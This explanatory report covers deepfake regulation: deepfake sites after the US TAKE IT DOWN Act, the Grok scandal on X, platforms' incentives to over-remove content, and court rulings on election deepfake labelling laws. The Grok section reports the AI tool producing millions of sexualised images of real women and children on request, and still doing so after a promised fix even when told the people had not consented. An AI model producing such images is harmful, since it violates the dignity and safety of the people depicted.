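People can still use other websites after one closes. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down on 5 May 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened next on 4chan and two unnamed sites.

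The study compared each site's deepfake sections with other sexual content on the same site. For each deepfake section, it built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of the other sections that had followed the same trend before the House vote. This mix served as an estimate of how the deepfake section would have grown without the vote.

| Section | Average weekly posts compared with the estimate |
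|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 more |
| Website A, deepfakes | 737 more |
| Website B, AI-generated | 103 more |
| Website B, fakes | 17 more (probably chance) |
| Website B, celebrities | 65 fewer (probably chance) |

Of 1,000 opening posts that the researchers sampled on 4chan, 86% were requests for a deepfake, often of a girlfriend, wife, colleague or classmate. The researchers saw no sign that any of the three sites was taking images down.

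People on these sites posted and requested more deepfakes after the criminal law passed and a major site shut down. The study is stronger evidence that these two events were not enough to reduce the total there than that either one caused the increase, which it cannot establish. Posts on Website A began to rise in mid-March, before the vote, and 4chan had been offline for much of late April. The data also end in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to remove images within 48 hours.

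The tools also continued to reach customers. Indicator found ten nudify services using platforms run by companies such as Apple, Google, Meta and Telegram in the two weeks after the Act passed, and some could turn a single photograph into a short sexual video. Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it removed over 344,000 advertisements for such apps between November 2025 and January 2026, or about 3,700 a day. The Act's 48-hour rule covers images of victims, so no one can use it to have these advertisements taken down.

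### Grok

The quickest change to a product followed a scandal over Grok, the AI tool built into X. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of women and children so that they appeared in bikinis or less. Elon Musk, who owns X, joined in and had Grok put his own face on a picture of a man in a bikini, according to Techdirt. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

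Governments reacted within days. On 2 January 2026, India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to act, and Indian officials later said that X had blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts. On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers, so fewer people could make such pictures, but subscribers still could. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Britain's regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X on 12 January. About two days later, X said that it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users. The European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January.

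X faced publicity, the loss of access to two countries and the threat of fines at the same time, so it is impossible to say which of them made it act. The fix was also incomplete. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the announcement still got sexualised pictures in response to most of their requests, even when they said the people shown had not consented.

Police have since arrested several people for using Grok to make sexual images of children, in some cases after X reported them. Victims are suing xAI, Grok's maker, and xAI sued a user in July. That month xAI also went to court to block a Minnesota law against nudify tools, according to Masnick. In Europe, lawmakers responded to the scandal by adding the ban on such tools to the AI Act. The ban took effect about 11 months after the scandal began.

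The timing of these product changes suggests that companies tend to wait until a penalty is close.

| What companies faced | What changed | When |
|---|---|---|
| China's labelling rules, announced in March 2025 and in force from 1 September | Bilibili, Douyin and Kuaishou offered labelling tools | Late August and September 2025 |
| US removal duty, signed into law in May 2025 and in force from 19 May 2026 | X offered new reporting tools | 19 May 2026 |
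| EU marking duty, in force from 2 December 2026 for older tools | OpenAI began to mark text | October 2026 |
| Indonesia and Malaysia blocking Grok on 10 and 11 January 2026 | X restricted Grok's editing of real people for all users | About 14 January 2026 |

Changing the tool was also the only remedy that could work at the scale of the problem. Grok was making an estimated 270,000 sexualised images a day, and a removal duty would have let it continue while each victim had to find the image, report it and wait for it to be taken down.

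### How short a deadline can be

India cut its deadline for removing intimate images from 24 hours to two in February 2026, a few weeks after the Grok scandal. In the experiment on X, the platform took 25 hours to act on copyright claims. That would have easily met the American limit, but missed India's old limit by an hour and its new one by 23.

A shorter deadline matters to victims because other people can save and repost an image while it stays up. But there appear to be no public figures on how often platforms meet India's two-hour limit, or on how many lawful posts they delete to do so. To be sure of meeting such a limit, a platform needs staff or software ready at all hours to decide on complaints almost immediately, and the easiest decision is to remove the post.

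### What platforms wrongly remove

American law also makes removal the safe choice for platforms. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that the short deadline, the large fines and the protection for platforms that wrongly remove content in good faith create a "shoot first, ask questions never" approach. She expects false reports against transgender people, sex workers who consented to their pictures, and political speech that the government dislikes.

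The possible fines support the concern that platforms will delete images without checking requests closely. Suppose a platform thinks a request has only a 5% chance of being valid and that the FTC would penalise one failure in 100. Leaving the image up would then cost an average of about $27 (0.05 × 0.01 × $53,088), which is more than most single posts earn. Taking it down by mistake in good faith carries no legal liability, so a platform that considered only money would delete it.

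Nobody can yet measure how often this happens, because platforms don't have to publish how many requests they receive or refuse. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* asks them to add these figures to their regular transparency reports. An artist whose work is wrongly labeled can at least see the notice on the post and complain, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not require platforms to offer an appeal to someone whose lawful picture is removed.

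## How free speech law and platform immunity limit the rules

A campaign in the European Union (EU) that publishes a realistic AI video of an opponent must label it. In the United States, federal judges have ruled against three states that put similar duties on political posts and advertisements. The difference comes from the First Amendment to the Constitution, which limits the government's power to forbid or compel speech, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Courts have not so far used either to overturn a law that requires developers to mark files or platforms to remove intimate images.

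### How American courts judge a compulsory label

The First Amendment restricts compelled speech as well as censorship, because making people add words changes what they say. If a law applies only to certain subjects or messages, judges apply strict scrutiny, a test that most laws fail. The state must prove that it has a compelling interest, such as protecting elections, and that no measure less harmful to speech would serve it.

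Factual notices in commercial advertising face a looser test under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. A state may require advertisers to give factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell if the requirement is reasonably related to a purpose such as preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. A federal appeals court blocked a San Francisco rule on soft-drink advertisements because the health warning would have filled 20% of the space.

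Courts apply a moderately strict test to laws that require campaign advertisements to name who paid for them, and the Supreme Court upheld such requirements in 2010. States that require AI labels on political material want judges to treat those labels the same way.

Section 230 can defeat a state law before a judge reaches any of these tests, because states may not impose liability that conflicts with it. It bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of a user's post, and courts have applied it even when the platform knew about the post.

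### California's two laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political satire as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom denounced it, and on 17 September signed two laws on election deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

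AB 2655 required large platforms to remove certain election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report and to label others. X, the video site Rumble and the satirical website The Babylon Bee also challenged it. In August 2025 Judge John Mendez ruled that Section 230 overrode the law because platforms "don't have anything to do with these videos", according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. California then agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service, so Mendez did not need to decide whether the law also violated the First Amendment.

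California appealed in September 2025. In its brief, X Corp. argues that the state legislature acknowledged the Section 230 problem in its own records. Both sides had filed their main arguments by March 2026, but the lawyers' case history listed no decision as of August. If the ruling is upheld, better drafting will not save similar laws. A law that exempted satire, for example, would still leave the platform just as liable for a user's post.

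AB 2839 applied to people who post content, and Mendez blocked it on different grounds. The law banned deceptive digital media likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and some false depictions of voting machines and election officials. Satirists could publish such media if they labelled it, as could candidates who altered their own image. Anyone who received the material could sue.

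The reasoning is in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025). Mendez accepted that election deepfakes are a real danger and that California has a compelling interest in controlling them. The law failed anyway, for several reasons:

- It punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, which is discrimination by viewpoint.
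- It covered speech that was only "reasonably likely" to do harm, whereas defamation and fraud law usually require actual harm.
- Its label for satire had to be so large that it would often fill the screen. Mendez wrote that this "would kill the joke".
- It was too vague to follow. An AI video of a candidate calling for open borders might please some voters and repel others, and the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris parody.

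In an earlier ruling, Mendez thought a spoken notice on audio might survive by itself. He rejected this in 2025 because the provision applied only to candidates depicting themselves and left out the people most likely to deceive voters. He suggested that California could instead target lies about when and where to vote, or let only harmed candidates sue.

The order protects only the three people and companies who brought the case. A June 2025 Supreme Court ruling generally limits federal judges to orders of this kind. Anyone else sued for posting an AI parody of a California candidate can cite the decision in this case but would still have to defend the lawsuit.

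### Hawaii, Montana and Minnesota

Hawaii's Act 191 came closer to a pure labelling rule. It prohibited people from recklessly distributing political advertisements containing deceptive AI depictions without a disclaimer, from February to the general election in every even-numbered year. The disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout a video, in letters at least as large as any other text, and the advertiser had to cite the original footage. "Advertisement" covered almost any communication that supported or opposed a candidate.

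Judge Shanlyn Park ruled for The Babylon Bee on 30 January 2026 in its challenge to Hawaii's Act 191. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reproduces the opinion at length. Park objected that the law depended on a "risk" of harm to a candidate, a standard officials could interpret to suit their politics. Hawaii conceded that defamation law already covered much of what the act restricted, and offered no evidence that defamation law was insufficient.

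Montana's 2025 law was narrower still, applying for 60 days and only to AI content about a candidate or party that was intended to injure their reputation or otherwise deceive voters. It exempted genuine news coverage that made the use of AI clear. *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, 2026) describes the paper leaflets that led to the dispute. A political committee run by the former legislator Dan Bartel had posted AI images of candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun pins, to criticise their votes. Another image showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump.

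On 16 September 2026 Judge Susan Watters found that the law probably violates the First Amendment and stopped Montana from enforcing it against Bartel and the committee. The order is preliminary, so the case can continue. *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that complaints during the primary election had given Bartel and the committee good reason to fear prosecution. *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies* (Manney, 2026), an opinion column opposed to the law, gives viewpoint discrimination as the main concern.

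Minnesota's law is stricter than Montana's, but it remains in force. It criminalizes spreading an election deepfake without the depicted person's consent in the 90 days before an election. In February 2026, a federal appeals court refused to suspend the law because Mary Franson, a state legislator, had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). X lost an early ruling in a separate challenge because it had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Weld's *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law* (2025). Neither decision settles whether the law is constitutional.

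| Law | Who had the duty | Outcome | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2655 | Large platforms | Blocked, August 2025; state appealed | Section 230 |
| California AB 2839 | People who post | Blocked for those who sued, August 2025 | First Amendment, vagueness |
| Hawaii Act 191 | People who distribute political advertisements | Struck down, January 2026 | First Amendment, vagueness |
| Montana's 2025 law | People who run political advertisements | Blocked for those who sued, September 2026 | Probable First Amendment violation |
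| Minnesota's 2023 law | People who post | In force while lawsuits continue | Delay and lack of standing, not the merits |

About 30 states had laws on election deepfakes by May 2026, so most have not been through this test. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, an overview by the law firm Wiley, attributes the defeats in California and Hawaii to missing exemptions for satire. But a satire exemption would not have fixed the vague definitions of harm in either law, or California's different treatment of positive and negative fakes.

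### Education as the milder remedy

Both Mendez and Park named public education as a way to protect voters without restricting speech. The choice between compulsory labels and campaigns is therefore partly a legal one in the United States, because a state may not impose a label if a campaign would work about as well.

In the Hawaii case, experts for both sides agreed that better media literacy helps people recognise political deepfakes. The state's expert objected mainly that it would cost more than a ban, but the Supreme Court does not accept efficiency as a reason to restrict speech. Mendez also relied on evidence that crowd-written corrections, such as Community Notes on X, already work on a large scale.

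Education looks less effective in experiments than the judges assumed. In the trial by Geissler and colleagues, the gain from even the best lesson had mostly faded after two weeks. A state could use such results to argue that education is not enough, but it would then have to prove that its label works better, and labels reduce belief in misleading images only a little. Better evidence might help the state show that the alternatives are inadequate, but it would not save a law that is vague or that punishes only criticism.

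### Whether a label takes anything away

Supporters of these laws reply that a label adds information without removing anything. KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026) reports that the law's sponsor said it only requires disclosure. The leaflets could still have gone out with a label, carrying the same pictures and criticism, and readers would have learned that the candidates never posed with the flags.

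This is a good answer when people believe that a picture is a recording, because the label takes away only a false belief. But the image of a petrol pump dispensing banknotes was unlikely to fool anyone, and a disclaimer on it would have used space to tell readers what they already knew. The reply also leaves out that labels can reduce engagement and make people doubt true claims as well as false ones. A duty that covers only attacks puts these disadvantages on critics and spares people who publish flattering material.

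Kohls had already marked the Harris video as a parody, so the practical disagreement was only over the size and wording of the notice and the penalties for getting it wrong. A short caption beside the post would be much harder to attack as a burden than text that fills the screen, although viewers might not notice it. Mendez held that even a plain transparency rule faces strict scrutiny when it compels non-commercial speech. On that view, a smaller label would reduce the burden, but strict scrutiny would still apply.

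A labeling requirement is easiest to defend when the speaker is a candidate or a paid campaign. A separate California law requires candidates and committees to disclose AI in their advertisements, and it remained in place after the first ruling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). The disclosure resembles the "paid for by" line, and the law does not apply to private satirists.

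### Duties that no court has struck down

California has required AI developers to mark generated media since August 2026, and no court appears to have blocked the requirement. It differs from the election laws in three ways that matter to a judge. It applies whatever the content shows, so the state is not singling out a subject. It applies to companies selling a product, which makes it more plausible that a court would use the looser test for commercial speech. And the compulsory mark is hidden in the file, while users can decline the visible label, so jokes do not have to carry a disclaimer.

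California's duty to mark generated media is still open to challenge. In 2024, in a case brought by X, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that the state could not make platforms report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that its tool's output is non-commercial speech too. The argument would be stronger if the mark identified the user, because the Supreme Court has protected anonymous political leaflets since 1995, but California requires the mark to identify the company and its system, not the user.

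California's coming duties for platforms are more open to legal challenge because they involve users' posts, as AB 2655 did. The state can argue that a platform only has to pass on data already in the file, and does not have to judge whether a post is deceptive or remove it. No court has tested that argument yet.

### Intimate images

AB 2655 failed because Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act avoids this obstacle because Congress can add to or limit its own statutes. Section 230 also does not affect copyright law, which helps explain why X acted on researchers' copyright reports but not on their reports of non-consensual nudity.

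The First Amendment case for removal is stronger too, because the law protects an identifiable person who did not consent, and showing harm does not require guessing how voters will react. Before the Act, the highest courts of several states, including Illinois, Minnesota and Vermont, had upheld laws against sharing real intimate photographs without consent. Those rulings rested largely on privacy, which applies less well to deepfakes because a fake body reveals no private fact. Lawyers defending the Act will probably also have to rely on the injury to the person's reputation and dignity.

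A challenge to the Act is more likely to succeed against its 48-hour removal duty than against its criminal offence for images of adults. The offence does not apply to matters of public concern, but the removal duty has no such exception.

### Washington's attempt to override the states

The Trump administration wants one national AI policy in place of many state laws, but Congress has been reluctant. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also put some states' broadband funding at risk and directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones. The White House issued recommendations for legislation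 in March 2026.

Cancelling a state law takes an Act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, so an executive order cannot do it. None of these three appears to have displaced the state marking and labelling rules so far. Addicting Info's *How to label AI-generated content*, a guide dated 7 November 2026, still lists California's duties as current. If Congress overrode the state rules without replacing them, marking in the United States would depend on companies' pledges and on their willingness to use the systems they built for Europe.

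### How European law weighs the same interests

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but allows restrictions that have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim and are "necessary in a democratic society". European courts ask whether a restriction is proportionate and weigh expression against other rights, including the right to private life in Article 8, rather than starting from a strong presumption against content-based rules. A rule requiring a modest label on realistic deepfakes has a good chance of passing this test, especially because the AI Act lets satirists use a less intrusive notice. No European court appears to have ruled on the Act's labelling duty yet.

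Satire still gets strong protection. In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights ruled, by four votes to three, that Austria had violated Article 10 by banning the exhibition of a painting that put newspaper photographs of public figures' heads on naked bodies in sexual poses. The narrow vote shows how much can depend on the facts when courts balance rights case by case.

Compulsory labels can also fail legal challenges in Europe. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia over its "foreign agent" law, which made journalists and organisations attach that description to everything they published. The label was stigmatising and gave readers no reliable information about the content. An accurate AI notice on one video is very different, but such notices become less reliable when platforms wrongly attach them to genuine work.

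Platforms also have less protection in Europe than under Section 230. They lose immunity for illegal content if they know about it and do not act quickly, and the Digital Services Act adds a duty to reduce systemic risks. But EU law bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users post.

Courts outside the United States have objected most to laws that let officials decide what is true. Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026), in *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, count 409 measures on false or harmful online information, excluding American state laws. Governments or courts had repealed, withdrawn or struck down 34 of them. In India, judges rejected a rule that let a government unit identify false news about the government, after the comedian Kunal Kamra challenged it. Abbas and colleagues find that newer laws more often regulate platforms and the origin of content. India's 2026 rules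 on synthetic media follow that pattern, since a platform can label a video based on how it was made, without an official ruling on whether its message is true.
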